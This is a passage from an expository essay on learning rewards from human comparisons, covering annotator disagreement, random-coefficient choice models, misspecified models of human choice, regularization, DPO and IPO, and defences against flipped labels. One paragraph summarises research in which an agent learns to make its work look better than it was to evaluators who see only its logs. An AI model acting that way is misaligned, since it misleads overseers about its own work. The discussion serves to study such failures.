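Sincere disagreement can cause the same jump. Suppose we fit the model to groups A and B from the start of this section, with X and Y as the only items. If half the annotators come from group A, the pooled vote favours X. Starting from equal reliabilities, the fit gives group A a positive reliability and group B a negative one. If only 40% come from group A, the signs are reversed. The rescaled reward gap jumps from 2 to −2, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry gap moved by only 0.28. So a method that protects the rewards against spammers can make them more sensitive to who the annotators are.

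The model can't distinguish people with opposite values from saboteurs because it assumes one correct reward. Liu and colleagues also note that a single reliability value can't describe someone who judges some kinds of prompts well and others badly. They see the main challenge as deciding whether to estimate an average reward, a reward for each group or person, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement.

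### Recovering the whole distribution of values

A more ambitious approach is to estimate how values are distributed across the population. Economists want to estimate this distribution for choices such as which products people buy. Gautier and Kitamura (2009) explicitly treat this as an inverse problem in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*.

In their model, each person has a vector w of d weights, and each option has a vector x of d features, the first of which is always 1. A person says yes to an option if x · w is at least zero. The weight on the constant feature includes the person's random error and general inclination to say yes. The data contain one answer per person. *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model* (Gautier and Le Pennec, 2017) derives the same model from a choice between two alternatives. "Yes"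 means choosing the first alternative, and the remaining features in x are the differences between the two alternatives' features.

Only the sign of x · w matters, so we can scale both vectors to length 1. Each person and each option is then a point on a sphere, and people say yes to the options within 90 degrees of them. If f(w) is the density of people at the point w, the share who say yes to option x is

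r(x) = ∫ f(w) dσ(w), over the half-sphere centred on x,

where σ measures area on the sphere. Mathematicians call this forward map the hemispherical transform. The inverse problem is to find f, the distribution of people's weights, from the shares r.

Half the information is lost because two people with exactly opposite weights, w and −w, give opposite yes-or-no answers to every option, apart from ties. Adding equal numbers of both to the population therefore pulls every share towards 50%, whichever w we choose. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the shares don't distinguish them, even though everyone puts B in the middle in the first and A in the middle in the second.

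Gautier and Kitamura generalize this by splitting the density into an even part, (f(w) + f(−w))/2, and an odd part, (f(w) − f(−w))/2. The transform turns the even part into a constant share of one half, so we can't recover it from the data. If the density is 0.3 at w and 0.1 at −w, we can recover the difference of 0.2, but densities of 0.2 and 0 would give the same difference.

The average of people's scaled weights is therefore much easier to recover than how much they disagree. The average depends only on the odd part, but measuring the spread also requires the average squared weight on a feature, which depends only on the even part because w and −w have the same squares. So a method that infers the spread of values from one choice per person must rely partly on assumptions.

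Gautier and Kitamura restore uniqueness by assuming that everyone's weights lie in one half of the sphere. This holds if one weight has the same sign for everybody, for instance if nobody likes a product more because it costs more. Two people can then never have opposite weights, so f(w) is twice its odd part where the odd part is positive, and zero elsewhere. Gautier and Le Pennec show that it is enough to make the weaker assumption that if anyone has weights w, nobody has weights −w.

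For chatbot answers, the half-sphere assumption would hold if, for example, everyone put some positive weight on accuracy. The uniqueness result also requires options whose features vary in every direction and without limit, which excludes features with only two values, such as whether an answer contains code.

The case of two weights per person, where the sphere is a circle, shows why the inverse is discontinuous. If everyone lies on one half of the circle, the share who say yes to an option is the share of people beyond a certain angle. As we turn the option around the circle, this share changes at a rate equal to the density of people at that angle. Recovering the density therefore means taking a derivative, as in the earlier example of finding a car's speed from its position.

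Suppose one population is spread evenly over the half-circle, and another forms 50 clusters, with a density that rises to twice the average within each cluster and falls to zero between them. In any comparison, the share of people who choose a given option differs between the two populations by at most 0.32 percentage points. With 5,000 clusters, the largest difference is 0.0032 points. Adding clusters can make the difference in the data as small as we like, while the two densities stay just as far apart.

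A solution may also not exist. Gautier and Kitamura prove that the shares can come from a density of the kind they consider only if the shares vary smoothly enough from option to option, and shares with sampling noise generally don't. All three of Hadamard's conditions therefore fail, which makes this the clearest case of strict ill-posedness in preference learning.

We can write the density as a sum of waves on the sphere, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. Low-degree waves describe broad patterns, and high-degree waves describe fine detail. The transform removes every wave of even degree except the constant. It multiplies a wave of odd degree k by a factor that shrinks roughly as k^(−d/2), so the inverse has to divide by that factor. On the circle, the inverse multiplies a wave of degree 1 by 0.5, one of degree 21 by 10.5 and one of degree 201 by 100.5. Sampling noise contains waves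 of every degree, so the magnified noise has no upper limit. Truncating the sum at a finite degree stabilises the inverse by limiting this magnification.

Gautier and Kitamura drop all waves above a cut-off T. The magnification then has a limit, and the estimate varies continuously with the data, but any detail finer than the cut-off is lost. The random error grows as T^((2d−1)/2)/√N, where N is the number of people, and the error from the missing detail shrinks as T^(−s), where s is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the density. Setting the two equal gives the best rate for the cut-off, T ∝ N^(1/(2s+2d−1)), and the total error then shrinks as

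N^(−s/(2s + 2d − 1)).

The table gives the factor by which the number of people has to grow to halve the error when the density has s = 2. For comparison, halving the standard error of an ordinary average always takes four times as many people.

| Weights per person | If we could observe each person's weights | From one yes-or-no choice per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | 23 |
| 5 | 16 | 91 |
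| 10 | 91 | 2,900 |
| 20 | 2,900 | 3 million |

The second column grows because a distribution in more dimensions has more detail to estimate. The third grows faster because the transform also shrinks fine detail more strongly in higher dimensions. Gautier and Le Pennec prove that no estimator can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case, so a better method wouldn't help much. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the factor for halving the error would have more than 1,200 digits.

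Economists commonly avoid the problem by assuming that the weights follow a known family of distributions, such as the normal. They then have only a few parameters to estimate, and the estimation problem is usually at worst ill-conditioned. But the assumed family then determines whatever the choices leave undetermined, including the part of the distribution that they can't reveal at all.

### Asking each person more than once

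Several comparisons per person would recover much of the missing information. Suppose people split 50–50 between X and Y. Everyone might be undecided, or half might always prefer X and half always prefer Y. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases, but asking everyone twice can, because undecided people repeat their first answer only half the time, while people with firm preferences always repeat it.

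Having each person compare A with B and then B with C would also distinguish the two populations that ranked A, B and C differently. People who prefer A to B always prefer B to C in the first population, but always prefer C to B in the second. Asking each person to pick the best of the three answers would work too, because nobody in the first population would pick B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from work on DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues (2024). They found that pairwise comparisons alone can be insufficient when groups have different preferences that the developer can't observe, and they proposed ternary feedback, in which people judge three answers.

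In Gautier and Kitamura's model, each answer places a person in one half of the sphere. Two answers from the same person narrow this to a wedge, and d well-chosen answers can confine them to a region as small as we like. We could then count the people in each region directly, without assuming that nobody has opposite values. This requires each person's weights to stay the same between questions. The weight that absorbs random error probably changes, which blurs the edges of the regions. With thousands of features, nobody could answer enough questions, so a developer would still have to assume something simpler, such as a small number of groups.

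Such methods need datasets that record who made each comparison. MultiPref does, and its annotators contributed about 180 labels each on average. Jha also looked at HelpSteer2, from which the annotators' identities had been removed, and PRISM, in which no two people judged the same conversation.

If a developer can tell groups A and B apart, they can fit a reward for each. X's reward is 2.2 higher than Y's in group A and 1.4 lower in group B. Hiring fewer people from group A then makes that group's estimate less precise but doesn't shift it. The developer still has to decide how much weight each group should get, and can't work that out from the comparisons. If both groups get equal weight, X's average reward is 0.4 higher than Y's, but Y's is higher if group A gets less than about 39% of the weight.

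## How much does a wrong model of human choice matter?

A developer who fits separate rewards for groups A and B still assumes that the people in each group choose according to the Bradley-Terry curve. If they don't, the inferred rewards will be wrong even if every label is accurate, because the developer has inverted the wrong forward map.

More data doesn't fix this, just as it doesn't fix an unrepresentative pool of annotators. Suppose A and B are equally good, but people choose A 55% of the time because it always appears first. In N comparisons, this habit gives A an extra 0.05N wins. The curvature is N/4, so the linear formula gives A an estimated lead of 0.2 for any N. Sampling noise adds an error of about 2/√N. The two errors are equal at 100 comparisons, but at 10,000 the noise is only 0.02, while the error from the habit is still 0.2. Showing the answers in random order would remove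 this particular bias, but developers can't design comparisons to avoid a habit they don't know about.

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward.

### A rare quirk that ruins the inference

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for rewards inferred from demonstrations. A person performs a task, and an algorithm finds the reward under which the person's actions are most probable. This requires a model of how people act given a reward. The usual one is noisy rationality, in which people take better actions more often. Hong and colleagues measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's real action probabilities and the predicted ones.

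Their first theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as we like. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for this person is more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from an unlucky sample.

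In a version of their example, someone picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), where θ is unknown. The reward is highest for high numbers if θ is near 1, and for low numbers if θ is near 0. The person picks 0.999, so a developer who assumes noisy rationality infers that θ is near 1. But suppose the person has a quirk: when θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.999. A developer who knew this would infer that θ is near 0. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the quirk affects only about 6 choices in 10,000, and a narrower interval makes it even rarer.

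Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial, because it places the quirk exactly on the action the person took, and they think it unlikely in practice. It is also harder to reproduce with comparisons, which have only two possible answers. For an evenly matched pair, a divergence of 0.01 can move people's choice rate from 50% to at most 57%. For near-unanimous pairs, however, a small divergence can change the reward gap substantially. If the model predicts that one person in a million prefers the worse answer and the true figure is one in a thousand, the divergence is only 0.006, but the reward gap is 6.9 instead of 13.8.

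### When the reward error stays in proportion

The second theorem is more encouraging. It assumes that a single reward fits best and that the model is "strongly log-concave", meaning that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward's parameters, curves downwards by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (the average divergence between people's behaviour and the model).

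With unlimited data, the bound can be proved in two steps. The training loss is lowest at the inferred parameters θ̃ and has a curvature of at least c, so it is higher at the true parameters θ* by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². Apart from a constant, the loss is the model's average divergence from people's behaviour, which can't be negative. The loss at θ* therefore exceeds the minimum by at most the divergence at θ*, so ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most 2/c times that divergence.

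This argument uses only the curvature of the assumed model, averaged over the data, so it also applies to comparisons. For Bradley-Terry with linear rewards, c is at least the slope factor times the smallest eigenvalue of the feature differences, the same product that limited the damage from poisoning. In the example of the answer that always appears first, the divergence is 0.005 and c is about 0.25, so the error is at most 0.201. The actual error is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2007. If the smallest eigenvalue were 0.01 instead of 1, the same divergence would allow an error as large as 2.

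The two theorems are compatible because the second one's assumptions exclude the people constructed for the first. A probability that jumps by a factor of a billion when θ crosses 0.001 isn't log-concave. As with differentiation, stability depends on which errors we count as small. Hong and colleagues mention a similar pair of results for Bayesian inverse problems. One paper found that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and another proved stability under a different measure of distance between models.

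Log-concavity is plausible for simple choices. It implies that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The Bradley-Terry likelihood is always log-concave with linear rewards, but generally not with neural networks. The assumption of a single best reward also fails whenever the data leave some direction undetermined.

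Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise the second theorem on these grounds. They also object to measuring error as a distance between parameters, since a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all behaviour in opposite orders. They allow many rewards to fit the data and compare rewards by how they rank behaviour. Under this measure, an arbitrarily small mistake about how much people discount the future can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

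In the earlier robot example, the extra 9 at the halfway point and the loss of 10 one step later cancel at a discount of 0.9. If people really discount by 0.91, a net loss of 0.1 remains. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, a developer who assumes 0.9 still couldn't tell the altered reward from the original, but by people's own standard the two would differ by 100. Hong and colleagues prove that a wrong discount does limited damage, but they assume a single best reward, which rules out such undetectable alterations. The problem doesn't arise when people judge whole chatbot answers, because nothing is discounted. Skalse and Abate's result still applies there, so a wrong assumption about the overall amount of noise is harmless because it only changes the unit of reward.

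### Experiments with biased people

Hong and colleagues tested their bound in simulations. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some of these people underestimated that risk and others were short-sighted. The algorithm assumed neither bias and had to infer the value of the goal. Its error grew gradually with the size of the bias. The researchers found the same in the video game Lunar Lander, where the algorithm had to infer the position of the landing pad. This held both for players who misjudged the craft's acceleration and for players who were still learning.

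To study real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then inferred the pad's position using models that mixed near-optimal play and the imitation in different proportions. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

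These experiments are better evidence than the theorem's constants. For a mistaken belief about where moves lead, the bound on the divergence contains the factor 2|A|R/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of possible moves, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount. This factor is about 75,000 in the grid worlds, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing there. But each experiment had only one unknown number, so none had the poorly covered directions where a wrong model could matter most.

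In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. When they inferred rewards by assuming noisy rationality, the result could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. The accuracy lost by using the wrong model was much greater than the differences between biases under the right one.

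Irrationality often made the reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, revealing only 0.3% of the missing information about it. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough and merged otherwise, which revealed 50%. This resembles the earlier finding that noisy choices carry more information than error-free ones. The developer needs to know about the bias to benefit, but in many cases Chan and colleagues inferred the reward better by assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than by assuming noisy rationality.

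### Options that nobody considered

A developer can also be wrong about which options people were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

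In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a person can demonstrate only two routes, both long and mostly through lava, and picks the slightly better one. If the robot assumes that every other available route was shorter and had less lava, it infers that the person wants long routes and lava.

Freedman and colleagues simulated 24 cases of each kind of mistake about which options a person had, and measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. When the best option was unavailable to the person, and the robot's and the person's lists each contained options missing from the other, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's list included everything the person could do, the average loss fell to 0.23. When the best option was on both lists, mistakes about the rest made almost no difference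 on average. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so the harm came from a minority of cases. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a longer list for the robot.

Comparisons avoid this problem in its literal form, since the options are the two answers on the screen. But people may not see everything that matters about those answers. In the examples in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), evaluators see only a log of what an AI agent did on a user's computer. If the developer fits a reward as though the evaluators had seen everything, the agent can learn to make its work look better than it was. It can also learn to keep evaluators from underestimating its work by producing long logs that people dislike.

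### What people compare, and on which curve

Most of the evidence so far comes from demonstrations in games and control tasks, where people have to plan. Planning mistakes matter less when somebody judges a finished answer, but a developer can also misunderstand how people make comparisons. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), people compare two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. If people add up the rewards within each clip, they prefer the first, because only the second contains a penalty. If they judge how good the driving was, they prefer the second. A developer who assumes the wrong rule will infer the opposite of what the label means.

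According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two rules agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so this ambiguity is mostly absent from chatbot data.

A model can also assume the wrong shape for the choice curve. In one simulation from *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025), people choose the better answer 56% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 94% of the time when it is 2. Under Bradley-Terry, those rates imply gaps of 0.24 and 2.76. In the paper's simulations, DPO did well when choices followed the Bradley-Terry curve and worse the further they departed from it.

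This error can be corrected if the same curve applies to every pair. If A's reward exceeds B's by as much as B's exceeds C's, the gap between A and C is twice as large, so the three choice rates show how the curve responds when the gap doubles. Enough varied comparisons reveal the whole curve this way, leaving only the unit of reward undetermined. Kallus's methods, which don't fix the curve in advance, held up better than DPO when the true curve was far from Bradley-Terry, though his language-model experiment was small and used simulated preferences.

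### When people miss the difference

No such cure exists if the curve varies from pair to pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* assumes that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the reward gap that people would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay to it, and η is a default habit, such as favouring the longer answer. A subtle factual error may create a large Δ but have a β near zero.

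Reward differences around a loop must add up to zero, as the cycle of A, B and C showed. The paper also proves the converse, that if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared pairs, some reward fits them exactly. We can find this reward by setting one item's reward to zero and adding up the log-odds along any path to each of the others. The log-odds pass this test when every pair gets equal attention, but usually fail it when attention is unequal.

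The paper applied the test to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. Even the best-fitting reward left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a true reward existed (p = 0.008). The failure is small but statistically clear, though the evidence weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win. The failure could also come from pooling different people and prompts. The test cannot be run on typical reward-model data, because each answer appears in only one comparison and the answers therefore form no loops.

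Passing the test doesn't make the reward right, either. If a confident tone always adds 2 to an answer's appeal, a reward can fit people's choices perfectly and still rank a confident answer above a better one.

When the test fails, the fitted rewards can reverse a ranking even if the majority gets every pair right. In the paper's example, the considered rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but people notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the differences between the other pairs. The table shows one version of this example, with all pairs compared equally often.

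| Pair | Considered reward gap | People choosing the better item | Prediction of the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| B over C | 1 | 88% | 75% |
| A over C | 2 | 60% | 73% |

The fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because it beats C so often that it has the most wins in total.

Neither more votes nor a better statistical method can recover the considered ranking from the choices alone. If 60% of people choose A over B, the log-odds are about 0.4. That fits a reward gap of 0.4 with full attention, a gap of 4 with a tenth of the attention, or a gap of −1 (B is better) with full attention and a default habit worth 1.4 in A's favour. The paper proves that, with suitable defaults, any rewards and any levels of attention fit any set of choice probabilities. An even split may therefore mean that the answers are equally good or that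 people missed the difference. Even if the developer knows how attentive people are, finding the better answer takes roughly a hundred times as many labels when people pay a tenth of the attention.

Other measurements can help separate these explanations. In the 31,854 trials the paper analysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times were informative. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The task had right answers, so response times may be less informative about preferences between chatbot replies.

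Horter, Markham and colleagues (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026) use a language model to estimate how likely each label is to reflect a cognitive bias, and adjust the assumed noise for that label accordingly. They report that this produces a more rational model even when the training preferences are strongly biased. The correction depends on the language model detecting the bias, which is hardest for the subtle differences that people miss.

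## What does regularization buy, and what does it cost?

A developer who knows nothing about a bias can't correct for it, but can still make the inferred reward more stable by penalizing large rewards. The standard method, Tikhonov (or ridge) regularization, adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. If each item has its own reward, the penalty uses the squared rewards instead.

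### More curvature, smaller rewards

The second derivative of λw²/2 is λ, so the penalty raises the curvature of the loss by λ in every direction. The linear formula for the effect of a change in the data becomes

Δw ≈ (H + λI)⁻¹ Δs.

With regularization, a changed label moves the weight in a given direction by an amount proportional to 1/(h + λ) instead of 1/h, where h is the curvature from the data in that direction and λ is the regularization strength.

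This stability comes at the price of bias. Near its lowest point, the loss from the data is roughly h(w − ŵ)²/2, where ŵ is the estimate without a penalty. Adding λw²/2 moves the lowest point to

w = ŵ · h/(h + λ).

The penalty therefore shrinks every weight towards zero, most strongly where the data are weakest. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, the curvature was 250 for the weight on length and 2.5 for the weight on code. With λ = 1, a flipped label on a code pair moves the weight on code by 0.29 instead of 0.4, but the penalty also removes 29% of that weight. With λ = 10, the flip moves it by 0.08, and the penalty removes 80%. The weight on length shrinks by 0.4% with λ = 1 and by 4% with λ = 10.

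The problem meets all three of Hadamard's conditions for any λ above zero. A best fit exists even for unanimous labels, because the penalty eventually outweighs any gain from larger rewards. It is unique because the loss curves upwards in every direction, and stable because that curvature is at least λ everywhere. By the argument used earlier for poisoning, changing the gradient by s moves the weights by at most ‖s‖/λ, however lopsided the comparisons are.

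But the penalty also sets reward differences that the data don't determine. If nobody compares poems with programs, for example, the data contain no evidence about which group has the higher average reward. Penalising the squared rewards still makes the rewards in each group sum to zero, so the average poem gets the same reward as the average program.

### A unanimous record

Suppose A and B have been compared ten times, and the penalty is λd²/2, where d is A's lead in reward. If A won k comparisons, the best fit satisfies

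k − 10σ(d) = λd.

The left side is the number of wins that the model fails to predict. Without a penalty, it would be zero. The table gives the solutions for two records that differ in one result.

| λ | Lead after 10–0 | Lead after 9–1 | Effect of the one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 2.20 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 5.25 | 2.17 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.36 | 1.99 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.24 | 0.4 |

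For the 9–1 record, the lead depends mostly on the data once λ is small. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the lead by only 0.18. For the unanimous record, the same reduction adds 1.9, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 2. The choice of λ then affects the lead more than whether A won nine comparisons or ten.

A penalty can also change the order of items. Suppose X has won 9 of 10 comparisons with a reference item whose reward we fix at zero, and Y has won 80 of 100. Without a penalty, X's reward is 2.20 and Y's is 1.39. With λ = 1, X's reward falls to 1.24 and Y's only to 1.31, so Y ranks first. This may be sensible caution about a short record, but it means an item can rank lower because annotators compared it less often.

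### Choosing the strength

If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the linear approximation gives an expected squared error of

(λ²w² + h)/(h + λ)²

for a direction with true weight w. The first part comes from bias and the second from sampling noise. The error is smallest when λ = 1/w², whatever the curvature. A true weight of 1 calls for λ = 1, and a true weight of 0.1 calls for λ = 100. So the best penalty depends on the size of the quantity that the developer is trying to estimate.

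Mathematicians often choose λ from the size of the data error instead. The lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) describe the discrepancy principle, which takes the largest λ whose solution still fits the data to within roughly the known error. A closer fit would be pointless, since even the true solution misses noisy data by that much. In the 10–0 record, the misfit is the number of wins the model fails to predict, and the error we assume determines the lead. The lead is 1.4 if we allow a misfit of two wins, 2.2 if we allow one, and 2.9 if we allow half a win.

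Other rules choose λ using only the data. One tries a series of values and picks the one where the solution changes least from one value to the next. Another, the L-curve criterion, picks the λ that minimises the product of the solution's size and its misfit. In 1985, Bakushinskii proved that no such rule can work for every strictly ill-posed problem, a result known as the Bakushinskii veto.

To prove this, suppose a rule that uses only the data always converges to the right answer as the error shrinks to zero. Suppose its input is a record of a car's position with a tiny ripple in it. The record might be exact, in which case the car's speed really did fluctuate and the rule must return the fluctuating speed. But the same record might also describe a smooth journey measured with a tiny error, so as the ripple shrinks, the rule's answer must approach the smooth speed. The rule can do both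 only if small changes in position always mean small changes in speed, and the example of differentiation showed that they don't.

Knowing the error level removes the contradiction, though recovery can still be slow. Leonov and Lukyanenko bound the error of one regularized method by a bias term plus 2δ/√α, where δ is the data error and α is the strength of the penalty. To reach the right answer as δ shrinks to zero, α has to shrink to zero too, but more slowly than δ². If δ is 0.01, reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the second term from 0.2 to 2.

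The lecture notes point out that the veto doesn't rule out data-only methods for finite problems, and that random errors rarely resemble the worst case in its proof. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) shows that the veto doesn't carry over to random noise in general. Leonov and Lukyanenko do apply it to finite systems, but to singular ones with uncertain coefficients. They also argue that weight decay, the ridge penalty routinely used on neural networks, isn't true regularization when developers choose λ without reference to the data error. In their experiment, networks with weight decay failed to solve a singular pair of equations accurately. This result doesn't transfer directly to reward models, because those networks learned to map data to solutions, whereas a reward model is itself the solution.

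### When nobody knows the error rate

For rewards over a finite set of items, the veto is therefore more a warning than a prohibition. A developer can always choose some λ that gives a stable answer, but the comparisons alone may not show whether that answer is good.

Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018), in *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto*, average repeated measurements of the same quantity and estimate the remaining error from how much the measurements vary. They prove that the discrepancy principle, applied with this estimate, converges to the true solution with probability approaching one. The method doesn't require knowing the distribution of the errors, but the measurements must be independent and right on average.

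With annotators, the second condition is harder to meet. Suppose each person who judges a pair picks A 90% of the time, so two people disagree 18% of the time. This could be a true 90% preference recorded without mistakes, which implies a reward gap of 2.2. It could also be a unanimous preference with a 10% flip rate, which implies an infinite gap. By repeating the question, a developer can measure how much the labels vary, but not how much of the variation is error, and can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. With one label per pair, the developer can't even measure the variation without pooling different pairs.

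A developer can instead tune λ on cases with known answers. *A Bilevel Approach for Parameter Learning in Inverse Problems* (Holler, Kunisch and Barnard, 2018) chooses the penalty whose solutions come closest to the truth on a training set, and gives conditions under which the solution is stable with respect to both the data and λ. For chatbot answers, the known cases would have to come from questions with agreed answers or from simulated annotators, and the best λ for those may not suit real disagreements. Held-out comparisons are easier to get, but they contain the same mistakes and cover the same kinds of pairs as the training data.

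### When a penalty makes little difference

In ranking theory, where items have many comparisons each, the penalty often makes little difference. Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood with a ridge penalty finds the top K items with the fewest comparisons possible, up to a constant factor. They assume that the compared pairs are random and that the rewards stay within a fixed range.

Their choice of λ keeps the bias harmless. If each of n items takes part in M comparisons, λ divided by the curvature is of order √(ln n/M), so the penalty adds a bias of the same order as the largest sampling error. The bound by Han and colleagues gives the same order of error without any penalty, once M is large enough for its second term to be small. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (2020) also finds that, when some mistakes in the top k are acceptable, maximum likelihood is optimal but the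 spectral method is not.

These results require M to be at least of order ln n, with random pairs linking all the items. When each response appears in only one comparison, separate rewards have no unpenalised estimate, and the two methods are no longer interchangeable.

### DPO's penalty and unanimous labels

DPO's objective penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, but Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this penalty stops working when labels are unanimous.

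In the exact solution, a reward gap of d multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e^(d/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. After a 9–1 record, d is ln 9, so the odds rise by a factor of 9 when τ is 1 and by a factor of 3 when τ is 2. A stronger penalty weakens the model's response to a given reward, but it doesn't limit the reward itself. After a 10–0 record, d is infinite, so the model should never give the losing answer, whatever τ is.

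Small samples make this common. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single annotator always produces a unanimous record. Ordinary RLHF has some protection because developers fit the reward separately, and Azar and colleagues observe that the fitted reward is usually smaller than the labels imply. For example, a ridge penalty with λ = 0.1 would limit the reward gap from a 10–0 record to 3.36, and τ could then limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. Developers using DPO can get a similar effect by stopping training early.

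Azar and colleagues' remedy, called IPO (identity preference optimization), replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the recorded winner over the loser. If we use each pair in both orders, the IPO loss is, apart from a constant, proportional to

(h − 1/(2τ))².

Each label pulls h towards a finite target, and the loss rises if h overshoots it. For two answers compared only with each other, the best fit is h = (p − ½)/τ, where p is the share of comparisons that the first answer won. With τ = 0.1, h is 5 after a 10–0 record and 4 after 9–1. The difference between 6–4 and 5–5 is also 1, so flipping one of the ten labels always changes h by 1.

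IPO gains this stability because it scores each answer by how often that answer beats the others, which is essentially the Borda count, instead of estimating a Bradley-Terry reward. A 99.9% preference then counts for hardly more than a 99% preference, although the corresponding Bradley-Terry reward gaps are 6.9 and 4.6. The score also depends on which other answers are in the data.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

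Shrinking rewards is the wrong response if random flips have already made them too small. If each label has the same known probability ε of being wrong, a developer can use the correction by Chowdhury and colleagues, which replaces the loss ℓ(z) on a reward gap of z with

((1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z))/(1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the correct labels.

The correction removes bias by making each label count for more. The corrected loss has the same curvature as the original, but flipping a label shifts the gradient 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much. With ε = 5%, the correction turns a 9–1 record into about 9.4 wins and 0.6 losses, and a 10–0 record into 10.6 wins and −0.6 losses. Even with a ridge penalty of λ = 0.1, the leads are 2.4 and 5.8, so changing one result moves the lead by 3.4, compared with 1.4 before the correction.

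### Assuming the worst

Pessimism leaves the fitted reward alone and changes how the developer uses it. The developer considers every reward that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, known as a confidence set, and judges each answer by the lowest reward in that set. For a linear reward, if u is the feature difference between an answer and a reference answer, its worst-case lead is

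ŵ · u − c√(uᵀH⁻¹u),

where c sets the size of the confidence set. The square root is the standard error of the lead. This is the kind of penalty that Zhu and colleagues subtract for poorly covered options.

In the code example with c = 2, this rule selects an answer with code over the same answer without code only if its fitted reward is at least about 1.3 higher. An answer that is one unit longer needs a lead of only 0.13. The rule protects against rewards that are high by accident, but it also rejects unusual answers that really are better. A confidence set based on sampling noise also won't cover errors from a shared bias or a targeted attack.

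Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a related penalty for neural networks. Their reward model compresses each response into a few features meant to keep only what predicts preferences. Training then penalizes the language model for responses whose features lie far from those of its starting version, measured relative to the usual spread in each direction. They prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the space of compressed features. They prefer it to the usual KL penalty, which they say restricts the model too much because it acts on every token.

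### Removing the most dangerous comparisons

A developer can defend against deliberate flips by limiting the influence of the comparisons that would do the most damage if flipped. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed two such defences for DPO. Flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector proportional to the feature difference, so its possible effect depends only on how different the two answers are. The developer can calculate this without knowing which labels are wrong, and an attacker can't disguise it by flipping the label. One defence removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect. The other keeps them but gives them less weight the more their answers differ.

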